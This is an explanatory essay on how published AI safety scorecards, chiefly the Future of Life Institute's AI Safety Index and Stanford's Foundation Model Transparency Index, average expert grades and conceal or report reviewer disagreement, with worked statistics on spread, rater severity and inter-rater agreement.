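# How AI safety scorecards report disagreement among their expert reviewers

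## What an average grade leaves out

AI safety scorecards are published assessments of how responsibly companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop and release advanced AI systems. Nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers issue them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the fourth, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas of practice. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents where developers set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models has scored developers on transparency, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, which compares what companies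 do to avert catastrophic risks.

The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of its index lists "reputational pressure" on companies as an aim. When the index launched in 2024, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, spoke of giving the public "a clear picture" of where the companies stand. The results usually reach the public as letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could not report how much the reviewers' grades varied, because the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

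Some scorecards don't use panel grades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes SaferAI's method, which scores each criterion from 0 to 100% against a written description of each level. Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" when announcing a new version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. A lone author can state such doubt directly, but part of a panel's doubt appears as different grades for the same company, and the publisher decides how much of that disagreement to print.

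### From letters to numbers

A reviewer grade is the letter one expert gives one company in one domain, such as risk assessment. The publisher turns the letters into numbers and averages them to get the domain grade, then averages the company's domain scores to get its overall score. The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point scale:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
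|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Most neighbouring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but D- and F are 0.7 apart, so a reviewer's change from D- to F lowers the average more than any other one-step drop.

Turning the average back into a letter also loses information. The Institute appears to treat the values as floors, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. (The Institute's results text calls 2.28 a C+, which looks like a slip, since its table has C.) The scores in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) fit the same rule, with 2.13 a C and 1.55 a D+. If seven reviewers grade each of six domains,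 one reviewer who raises one grade by a whole letter adds 1/42, or about 0.024, to the overall score, and OpenAI was only about 0.02 short of a C+.

### Two panels with the same C

Suppose that two panels of seven each grade a company in one domain.

| | Reviewer grades | Average | Range | Sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | C, C, C, C, C, C+, C- | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Panel B | A-, B, B, C, D+, D, F | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

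The standard deviation measures how far grades typically lie from their average. It is calculated by squaring each grade's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of grades, and taking the square root. In Panel A, only two grades differ from 2.0, each by 0.3, so the squares add up to 0.18. Dividing by six gives 0.03, and the square root of that is about 0.17. In Panel B, the squares add up to 10.38, so the standard deviation is about 1.3.

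Both companies get a C. A reader who sees only that grade will probably assume it is what the experts think, which is about right for Panel A. But in Panel B, only one of the seven reviewers gave the company a C, while three gave it a B or better and three gave it a D+ or worse. Publishing the median, or middle grade, would not show this split, because it is also a C in both panels.

An average grade also doesn't show how much it depends on which experts were chosen. If the seven reviewers on each panel were a random sample from a larger pool of experts, which is a generous assumption, the standard error of their average would be the standard deviation divided by the square root of seven, or about 0.07 for Panel A and 0.5 for Panel B. A second sample from Panel B's pool could easily average 1.5 (a D+) or 2.5 (a C+). Removing the reviewer who gave the F would raise Panel B's average to 2.33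 (a C+), while removing the one who gave the A- instead would lower it to 1.72 (a C-). Removing any one reviewer from Panel A would change its average by at most 0.05.

Four of the seven experts on the Institute's 2024 panel also graded the 2026 edition, along with three who have joined since. When reviewers differ as much as they do in Panel B, a company's grade can rise or fall between editions because different people graded it, and a reader who has only the averages cannot rule that out.

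### Spread, outliers and dissent

Dispersion, or spread, is how far apart the reviewer grades behind one published grade are. The range and the standard deviation both measure it, but neither shows how the grades are distributed. A third panel might give B-, B-, C+, C+, C, C and F. The average is again 2.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Six of the grades are close together, but the F is an outlier, a reviewer grade far from the others for the same company and domain. Panel B's grades are widely scattered, with no obvious outlier. An outlier may be a mistake, or it may come from the reviewer who knows the subject best, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

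Dissent is a reviewer's stated disagreement with the result or with the reasons for it. A reviewer can give a different grade without dissenting: the one who gave a D+ in Panel B might accept C as a fair summary of the panel. Seven reviewers could also all give a C, with a standard deviation of zero, while one of them rejects the others' reasoning entirely. A minority statement is a text in which dissenting reviewers publish their reasons.

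How the panel arrived at its C also matters. The C in these examples is an average of separate grades, and nobody on the panel has to defend it. A consensus grade is one that the reviewers agree on after discussion. If Panel B had talked for a day and settled on a C, all seven reviewers would have accepted that grade, perhaps because some changed their minds or gave way. A reader can therefore take a consensus C as the panel's position, but can't read an averaged C that way, even when the separate grades are close together.

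### Why reviewers differ

In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) combined a literature review with expert interviews and sorted the causes of expert disagreement into ten types. Their examples come from health and nutrition, but they expect the list to apply in other fields, with some causes more common in one field than in another. Scorecard publishers can reduce several of these causes in advance. For example, the Future of Life Institute chooses reviewers who have expertise and no conflicts of interest, and gives them all the same evidence. Incompetence, financial interest and unequal access to information should then explain less of the disagreement. Four other sources remain: how severely reviewers grade, how they weigh evidence, how they interpret particular facts, and what they value.

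Severity is a reviewer's general tendency to mark low or high. Researchers who study examinations and performance ratings have a standard way to model it, which *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* sets out. In simplified notation:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − βₖ − η

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the mark just below. θ is the true quality of the work, βₖ is how hard it is to earn mark k on that item, and η is the rater's severity. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of giving the higher of the two marks by about 2.7.

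People who use the same criteria can still differ widely in severity. In *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching*, eight supervisors rated apprentices with one shared framework, and their severities ranged from −1.57 to 0.80. By the formula, the most lenient supervisor's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about eleven times the harshest supervisor's, for the same apprentice on the same item. Without the most lenient supervisor, who was unusually lenient, the ratio is just under four. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection*, 55 raters assessed six candidates for a senior post among trainee doctors, and five of the raters gave the top mark to every candidate on every question they rated. These studies of teaching and medical training don't show how severity varies among AI experts,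 but they give reason to doubt that reviewers who share a grading scale apply the same standard.

If a publisher disclosed how harshly each reviewer grades, readers could correct for it. On a panel of seven, a reviewer who marks every company 0.7 lower than colleagues do lowers each company's average by 0.1, which can affect whether a company "fails" but doesn't change the ranking. The correction is limited because a reviewer's severity can fluctuate from one judgment to the next, as *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* notes. It is also limited where different reviewers grade different domains, since a domain can look weak partly because harsher people graded it.

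Reviewers who agree on how a company performs in each area can also give it different overall grades because they weight the areas differently. For example, two reviewers might agree that a company deserves an A for internal safety testing and a D for external testing. If one counts internal testing twice as heavily, that reviewer's overall grade is (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3.0, a B. If the other counts external testing twice as heavily, the result is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.0, a C. Disclosed weights would let a reader who cares mostly about external testing recompute the grade accordingly.

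Reviewers can also read the same fact differently. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers had little information about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some concluded that there was "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. An empty record can mean that nothing happened or that nobody felt able to speak. The evidence on Chinese companies raises a similar problem, because the Institute leaves reviewers to judge whether a company is more likely to follow its own voluntary pledges or a draft law that is not yet in force. Deroover and colleagues give the more everyday example of whether studies of alcohol in general count as evidence about wine. Disclosing this kind of disagreement is especially useful because more evidence may settle it. It would show readers which fact to check and companies which document to publish.

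Disagreements over values are harder to resolve. Deroover and colleagues point out that experts can weigh values in different but equally rational ways. Two reviewers might agree on what a company does for the military and which safeguards it applies, yet grade it far apart because one of them objects to weapons work in principle. More evidence would not settle their disagreement, and averaging a B and an F into a D+ expresses neither view. Readers who knew that the gap came from values could side with the reviewer whose values they share, though that would be a poor way to settle a question of fact.

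Readers who aren't told why experts disagree tend to supply their own explanation. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked Americans to rate possible causes of scientific disputes. The answers fell into three groups: scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject. People's ratings appeared to depend more on their attitudes and worldviews than on what they knew about science. A reader who distrusts AI experts could therefore attribute the spread in Panel B's unexplained grades to bias or incompetence.

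### A ladder of disclosure

Publishers can reveal more or less of all this. The options form a rough ladder, here applied to Panel B:

1. Average only. The reader sees a C and can make every mistake described above.
2. Unattributed comments. The publisher quotes reviewers without naming them or giving their grades. The reader learns that someone objected to something, but not whether the objection cost the company a third of a letter or three letters. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* is on this rung.
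3. A summary of spread. The publisher adds a range or a standard deviation, for example "C, from F to A-". The reader can now tell Panel B from Panel A, though not why Panel B disagrees.
4. Anonymous individual grades. With all seven letters in view, the reader can tell a lone outlier from a panel that is split throughout.
5. Named grades. The reader can connect each grade with the reviewer's field and public positions. Reviewers become answerable for their grades, and companies know whom to complain to.
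6. Named grades with minority statements. Those who disagree give their reasons, and the reader can at last separate a quarrel over facts from a quarrel over values.

The order is rough because a publisher could print the standard deviation of the grades without any comments. Readers would then know how much the reviewers disagreed, but not what they disagreed about.

On the fourth rung, low grades are easier to interpret if the publisher gives each reviewer a fixed code. If "Reviewer 4" grades all nine companies a full letter below everyone else, Reviewer 4 is probably a severe grader. If Reviewer 4 does so for only one company, the cause is more likely to be something about that company. Without codes, the two cases can look identical. But codes also make it easier to work out which named reviewer gave an anonymous grade. On a panel of seven whose members are public, a consistent pattern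 of grades across nine companies may be enough to identify a reviewer.

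## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. None of them gives a range or standard deviation for the reviewers' grades, or describes reviewers discussing their grades. Readers can still learn something about disagreement on the panel from the comments the Institute quotes and, less obviously, from the decimals in its scores.

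### How the panel grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence on each company from its own documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that companies can choose to answer. They send the evidence to the reviewers in grading sheets. The July 2026 sheets covered 37 indicators, sorted into six domains of four to ten indicators each. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and can add a short justification and recommendations. All six domains count equally towards the overall score.

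Not every reviewer grades every domain. For the 2024 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose one group of reviewers to grade existential safety (how companies plan to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities) and another to grade current harms. It invited all the reviewers to grade the other four domains, but some graded only the ones they knew best. In later editions, the Institute matched reviewers to domains by expertise.

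Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator. In July 2026 the Current Harms domain had nine indicators. Four were benchmark results, and the others included user privacy, watermarking, military use and how companies respond to serious incidents. One reviewer could therefore rely mostly on test scores and another mostly on a company's record. In 2024 the Institute encouraged reviewers to add "additional insights" of their own, so they may not all have used the same evidence.

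The grading sheets include a scale of absolute standards so that reviewers don't just rank companies against each other. The Institute also lists relevant laws and codes of practice for each domain, but tells reviewers to treat them as background, not as a rubric.

In its July 2026 section on limitations, the Institute acknowledges that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments" and that letting experts weight the indicators is in tension with keeping the grading consistent across panelists and domains. In July 2025 it wrote more bluntly that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies", but it has never estimated how large they are.

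### What each edition discloses

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers on the panel | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers per domain | Four or more | Not stated | At least three | Not stated |
| Domain scores with decimals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread of grades | No | No | No | No |
| Discussion among reviewers | None described | None described | None described | None described |

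The Future of Life Institute first stated its confidentiality rule in the second edition, writing on its July 2025 web page: "Individual reviewer grades remain confidential to ensure candid assessment." This presumably means that reviewers would grade less frankly if companies knew who gave them an F. The full reports of July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 repeat the rule without the reason. The 2024 account of the method doesn't mention confidentiality, though the Institute didn't publish individual grades then either. The Institute offers no evidence that confidentiality makes reviewers more candid, a question that researchers have studied in central banks and drug advisory panels.

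The rule against publishing individual grades covers little else. The Institute publishes the reviewers' names and biographies, the grading sheets, and the companies' survey answers. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence but can't see how each reviewer graded it. If all seven reviewers had graded everything in July 2026, there would be 378 individual grades behind the 54 published domain grades. As worded, the rule would allow the Institute to publish a standard deviation, since that isn't an individual grade.

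The newest edition gives the least detail about its grading. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute said that it averaged a domain's grades only if at least three panelists had submitted them. The July 2026 report repeats that sentence without the condition. It also replaces the decimal scores for each domain with letter grades alone, but keeps decimals for the overall scores.

### What the decimals reveal

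Exact averages can reveal more than the publisher intended. The calculations below, which the Institute doesn't publish, assume that it averaged ordinary letter grades and rounded the results to two decimal places.

In July 2025 xAI scored 0.23 in existential safety. The lowest grade above an F is a D-, worth 0.7, so a panel of up to six reviewers could produce that average only with one D- and two Fs, or two D-s and four Fs. Either way, a third of the reviewers who graded xAI in this domain gave it a D- and the rest gave it an F. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek both scored 0, so every reviewer gave them an F.

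All 35 scores in that edition's other five domains are multiples of 0.05. An average of two letter grades is always a multiple of 0.05. An average of four often isn't (1.175, for example, would appear as 1.18), and an average of six would often end in a rounded third, such as 1.67. The most likely explanation is that only two of the six panel members graded each of those five domains. If so, the panel's grade for a company's risk assessment in July 2025 was the average of two reviewers' grades.

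The December 2025 scores suggest that larger groups of reviewers graded at least some domains. If the same reviewers graded all eight companies on existential safety, six is the only number of reviewers from three to eight that fits every score. The scores for current harms fit three, six or seven reviewers. Readers can't make this calculation for July 2026 because there are no decimal scores.

### Traces of disagreement

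For each domain, the Institute summarises the reviewers' comments, quotes some anonymously, and sometimes gives the number of reviewers who made a point. In the July 2026 findings on risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while one credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research autonomously. The Institute names OpenAI as the leader in this domain, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+. It doesn't say how many people graded the domain, so "two reviewers" could be most of them or fewer than a third.

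In one passage of the same edition, the Institute says outright that "reviewers diverged" over the thin record on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, an example from the previous section. All three companies got an F for governance, so the grades don't show that reviewers had read the record differently.

Another disagreement in the Index is easier to miss. In July 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not have their own safety frameworks, but the Institute says they gained some credit for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference", so the reviewers evidently disagreed about how much credit a signature deserved. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

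The clearest ongoing disagreement is about open weights. When a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run or modify it. In July 2025 the panel criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for publishing theirs, because malicious users can remove the safety protections. In the same domain, reviewers acknowledged that people who run a model on their own machines get the highest level of privacy. The December 2025 edition treated releasing weights as a form of support for outside safety research, but two reviewers questioned whether it might do more harm than good. They were objecting to the index's criterion as well as to the companies. If six people graded that domain, as the decimals suggest, these two were a third of the graders.

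Other reviewers have also objected to the measures used. One warned in December 2025 that readers should take the benchmark results "with a grain of salt", because the tests are narrow and companies sometimes game them. In July 2026 a reviewer wrote that the Current Harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute printed this comment in its section on limitations and agreed that its approach probably understates the harm. This is full dissent, because the reviewer rejects part of the basis for the grade. But readers don't learn whether the objection lowered the reviewer's own grades, or by how much.

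The index only occasionally shows how much weight reviewers gave to different factors. In July 2025 one reviewer explained why they gave extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks. If nobody has the power to act, the reviewer argued, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Readers can learn more about how a grade was reached from that remark than from most of the praise and criticism around it. In July 2026 the Institute added an indicator on military use of AI, but reported that reviewers had explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. Reviewers may have held Anthropic to a standard that they didn't apply to the others, or they may have left their reasoning about the others out of their comments.

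The 2024 findings on risk assessment and current harms include fewer comments from individual reviewers. One reviewer wanted larger human uplift studies, which test how much AI helps people to cause harm. Most of the other comments are attributed to "reviewers" or "the panel".

The Institute does publish some opinions under reviewers' names, but these are about the industry and not about particular grades. On the July 2026 web page, it quotes Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who said there was "good work being done on AI safety" but that companies had backed away from earlier commitments. It also quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The two comments clearly differ in tone, but the reviewers may still have given the same grades.

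The Institute's wording can also weaken reviewers' anonymity. In July 2025 it quoted a reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company for risk assessment but had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. The Institute referred to "her assessment", which reduces the number of people the reviewer could be from six to three.

### From "one reviewer" to "the panel"

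The Index attributes some comments to more reviewers in its summary than in its detailed findings. In the July 2026 findings on safety frameworks, one reviewer judged that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by giving up its commitment to pause development unilaterally and promising only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. The Institute's key findings attribute this argument to "reviewers" and apply it to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together. The conclusion calls it "the panel's assessment". Axios then reported that the panel had said the companies' changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios relayed the summary fairly, but readers of the article could not tell that the quoted words came from one reviewer's comment about Anthropic.

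One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The key findings omit "sensible" and say that panelists judged efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "entirely inadequate".

Other reviewers may well have agreed with both judgments in comments that the Institute didn't quote. Russell's public remark about abandoned commitments suggests some wider support for the first. But a reader can't tell from the published text alone whether all seven reviewers hold a view or whether one reviewer holds it and nobody contradicted it.

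Press coverage has mostly treated the panel as a single judge. In December 2024 TIME wrote that seven independent experts had evaluated companies across six areas. This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that all seven graded every area, when the Institute said only that each area had at least four graders. The Future of Life Institute's page for that edition lists an IEEE Spectrum article whose summary reported "mostly Ds and Fs", and a Tom's Guide headline about Meta receiving an F. The Institute's current page lists nearly twenty headlines, several of them about companies retreating from their promises and none about disagreement among the reviewers. Headlines rarely have room for such detail, and the Institute gave reporters no figure for the disagreement.

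### What one reviewer can change

A single reviewer's effect on a company's score depends on how many reviewers graded the same domain. If one of n reviewers raises a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, its domain score rises by 1/n of a letter and its overall score by 1/(6n). These figures and the comparisons that follow are not the Institute's.

| Reviewers in the domain | Rise in the domain score | Rise in the overall score |
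|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.024 |

In July 2026 Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. The gap before rounding is less than 0.02, so the order would have reversed if one of the seven reviewers had graded Alibaba Cloud one letter higher in any one domain. The published letter grades favor Alibaba Cloud, which has a D- in governance where Z.ai has an F, and the two companies have the same grade in the other five domains. Z.ai's lead therefore comes from the decimal scores behind these grades, which the Institute didn't publish.

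OpenAI's overall grade is nearly as sensitive to a single reviewer. It fell from 2.31, a C+, in December 2025 to 2.28, a C, in July 2026, and the Institute's scorecard marks the change with a downward arrow. A grade one full letter higher from one reviewer in one domain would certainly have restored the C+ if that domain had six or fewer reviewers. With seven, it probably would have, depending on how the Institute rounded 2.28.

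One reviewer lowering one domain's grade by about one and a quarter letters would produce the fall of 0.03, if seven people graded that domain. OpenAI's grades fell in three domains, rose in two and stayed the same in one, so the fall was not one reviewer's doing. Between the editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the Institute added two indicators, so the fall may not reflect any change in OpenAI's practices.

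The index's best-known result, which the Institute has stressed in each of the last three editions, is that no company scored above a C+. Anthropic came close each time, scoring 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, while a B- starts at 2.7. If most domains had two graders in July 2025, Anthropic would have received a B- had one reviewer raised its grade in one of those domains by a full letter. In December 2025, the same change would have been enough in any domain with five or fewer graders.

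One reviewer can change a domain grade even more easily than an overall grade, because a domain grade isn't averaged with other domains. In July 2025, OpenAI got an F for existential safety with a score of 0.67, just under the 0.7 needed for a D-. Google DeepMind got a D- with 0.77. The Institute linked OpenAI's F to its deteriorating safety culture and quoted a reviewer who said the company had lost most of its safety researchers. But if either three or six people graded OpenAI, the F would have been a D- had one of them chosen the next grade up.

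The Institute itself can also move a score by such amounts. In 2024 it took one grade step off the transparency grade of companies that didn't engage with its survey. A step is usually worth 0.3 or 0.4, so the penalty lowered a company's overall score by about 0.05 to 0.07, more than if one of four reviewers had lowered a grade by a whole letter.

The larger gaps depend much less on individual grades. In July 2026, Anthropic was 0.38 ahead of OpenAI. With seven reviewers in every domain, closing that gap would take about 16 one-letter changes, and closing the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would take about 29. A single reviewer who favoured one company by a full letter in all six domains would add only 0.14 to its score. The index is therefore fairly good evidence that this panel put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest. It is weak evidence about the order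 of companies 0.01 or 0.02 apart, or about which side of a letter boundary a company belongs on.

### How much spread an average can hide

A domain's average grade limits how much its reviewers can have disagreed. If the average is 0, every reviewer gave an F, and if it is 4.3, every reviewer gave an A+. For averages in between, the limit follows from simple algebra, which again is not the Institute's.

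Call a reviewer's grade x and the average of all the grades m. No grade exceeds 4.3, so x² is never more than 4.3x. Averaging over the reviewers, the average of the squared grades is at most 4.3m. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average of the squares minus m². It is therefore at most 4.3m − m², and so

SD ≤ √(m(4.3 − m))

This standard deviation divides by the number of grades. The sample version, which divides by one less than that number, would be about 8% larger for seven reviewers.

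Some of the December 2025 scores show how loose the limit is:

| Company and domain | Average | Largest possible SD |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, information sharing | 3.74 | 1.45 |
| Anthropic, risk assessment | 3.18 | 1.89 |
| Google DeepMind, current harms | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic, existential safety | 1.22 | 1.94 |
| Z.ai, existential safety | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek, existential safety | 0.00 | 0 |

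The limit is highest for an average of 2.15, halfway up the scale, where the standard deviation could also be 2.15, or more than two full letters. Even Anthropic's 3.74, the highest domain average in the first three editions, would allow a standard deviation of nearly a letter and a half. The standard deviation reaches the limit only if every reviewer gives either an A+ or an F. No sensible group of experts would grade that way, but the published averages don't rule it out. Four A+s and three Fs, for example, average 2.46, a C+, which is the grade Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received for risk assessment in July 2026.

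An average near the bottom of the scale puts a tighter limit on how much reviewers could have disagreed, especially if the number of reviewers is known. Z.ai's average of 0.33 allows a standard deviation of up to 1.14 if that number is unknown. If six people graded it, their grades add up to 2.0, so nobody gave more than a C. The widest possible split is one C and five Fs, which has a standard deviation of 0.75.

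A letter grade published without its numerical average can hide disagreement. An F covers every average from 0 to just under 0.7, so a company could get an F even if one of seven reviewers gave it an A+ and the rest gave it Fs, which averages 0.61. In December 2025, scores of 0.00 for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud on existential safety showed that the reviewers were unanimous. In July 2026, the Institute gave an F in 18 of its 54 domain grades without publishing the averages, so readers can't tell which of those were unanimous.

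## Scorecards scored against a fixed rubric

The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much an indicator counts. SaferAI and the Stanford-led team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index give their scorers much less freedom. Each splits its assessment into dozens of narrow criteria, writes down in advance what earns a point or a percentage, and has its own researchers do the scoring. Scorers still disagree, and the Stanford-led team reports how often. SaferAI describes how it settles disagreements but doesn't count them.

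### SaferAI: one scorer and two reviewers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. One SaferAI researcher gave the first scores for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment (the measures that keep a risk acceptable), and a second researcher gave them for risk governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies.

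SaferAI's team repeated this review "until disagreements were minimal". Its account of the method doesn't include how many scores changed, or by how much. Even those figures wouldn't measure inter-rater agreement, which compares independent judgments of the same thing. The reviewers were checking scores that a colleague had already given, and may have stayed close to them.

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could reach different scores. Their scale has seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 25% if its framework "partially" addresses a criterion and 50% if it does so "moderately", and the boundary between the two isn't always clear. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. SaferAI weights its criteria, so the change would be larger for some criteria and smaller for others.

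The same person gave the first score to all twelve companies on any given criterion, so that person's severity should hardly affect the companies' ranking. Differences in severity could still distort comparisons between governance and the other areas, because a different person scored governance. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would get 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI is still immature. A more lenient governance scorer would also widen the gap, but leniency is unlikely to be the main cause because the median company scored 20% for governance, about the same as in the other areas.

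### Double scoring at Stanford

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its training data, and each "yes" earns one point. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company in the first edition, each recording a score, a source and a justification. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also used two independent scorers.

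| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Scores | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Initial disagreements | 148 | 206 | 138 |
| Agreement rate | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Disagreements per company | 14.8 | 14.7 | 10.6 |

An agreement rate of 85% is less impressive than it looks, because two people who awarded points at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

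κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of scores on which the two scorers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 0 if they did no better than chance and 1 if they always agreed. The team reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Working backwards gives a pₑ of about 0.55, so the scorers' agreement was about two-thirds of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

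If both scorers awarded points at about the average rate, the average scores imply a kappa of roughly 0.7 for 2024 and between 0.75 and 0.78 for 2025. The scorers' agreement therefore improved in 2025, and not just because low scores made chance agreement more likely. The team rewrote most of the index that year, leaving only nine indicators unchanged and making several of the others more precise. It also scored a different set of companies, some of which disclosed very little and may have been easy to score.

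In all three editions, the scorers discussed their disagreements until they agreed, so each published score is a consensus grade. In 2023 they also merged their two justifications into one, so readers can't tell whether they had agreed from the start. Disagreements that year usually arose because one scorer had overlooked a relevant document or because the two interpreted an indicator differently. Discussion should reliably fix an oversight, but it is less reliable for a difference of interpretation, where the more persuasive scorer may win.

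### How companies contest their scores

The 2023 team sent each company its 100 scores, with sources and justifications, and allowed two weeks for a response. All ten companies replied. Eight contested specific scores, an average of 8.75 each, and gained a net average of 1.25 points. Many challenges came from misunderstanding what an indicator meant. The team promised to keep the correspondence private, so readers can't judge the arguments that failed.

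In 2024, companies submitted their own reports on the 100 indicators and then discussed their scores with the team over several weeks. The published reports reveal disagreements between the team and companies by identifying cases where a company had disclosed something useful but the team found it insufficient for a point.

Scores rose much more in 2025 than in 2023. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. In 2025 companies could earn points by disclosing more, whereas in the first edition they could cite only information that was already public by a cut-off date, so the larger rise doesn't mean that the scorers had made more mistakes.

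The process probably favours companies that take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The index team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and they attribute much of this to effort.

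Double scoring can't reveal a document that both scorers missed. For the 2025 edition, the team had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, which gives some idea of how common such gaps are. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on an average of eight. The team combined both sets of findings before scoring. Not every missed document would have changed a score, but the researchers' oversights affected about as many indicators as the scorers' disagreements did.

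### A rescoring from outside

Soon after a Stanford-led team published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, four critics responded on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open AI models. They rescored BLOOMZ, an open model that the team had listed under Hugging Face, and gave it 85%. Hugging Face had placed second to Meta, which scored 54, so the critics' score was more than 30 points higher than the original.

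They were not neutral, since by their own account they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Their figure also changed. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, an earlier version that one of them posted (Lambert, 2023), gave BLOOMZ 87%. In the later version, they admitted overlooking a point that the index awards for open weights.

Some of their objections are about facts that anyone can check. BLOOMZ got no point for disclosing who owned the hardware that trained it, but the critics wrote that this information was in the model's research paper, which its documentation linked to at the start. Other objections are about whether an indicator applies at all. The critics counted more than ten indicators that they considered meaningless for a free research model, such as how many people it affects, which nobody can track once anyone can download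 it. They also thought BLOOMZ had wrongly lost at least seven points on rules for its use, because its licence already covered them.

Their most basic objection was to how the index defined transparency. By their count, publishing a model's weights and training data earns only 3 of the 100 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. They argued that GPT-4 would score zero on an index designed for researchers.

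This dissent came from outside the panel, and no one could have predicted it from the agreement rate. Two colleagues who apply the same definition will agree that BLOOMZ fails an indicator, even if the indicator suits the model poorly. The 85.2% is good evidence that the team applied its rubric fairly consistently, but it doesn't show whether other experts would accept the rubric.

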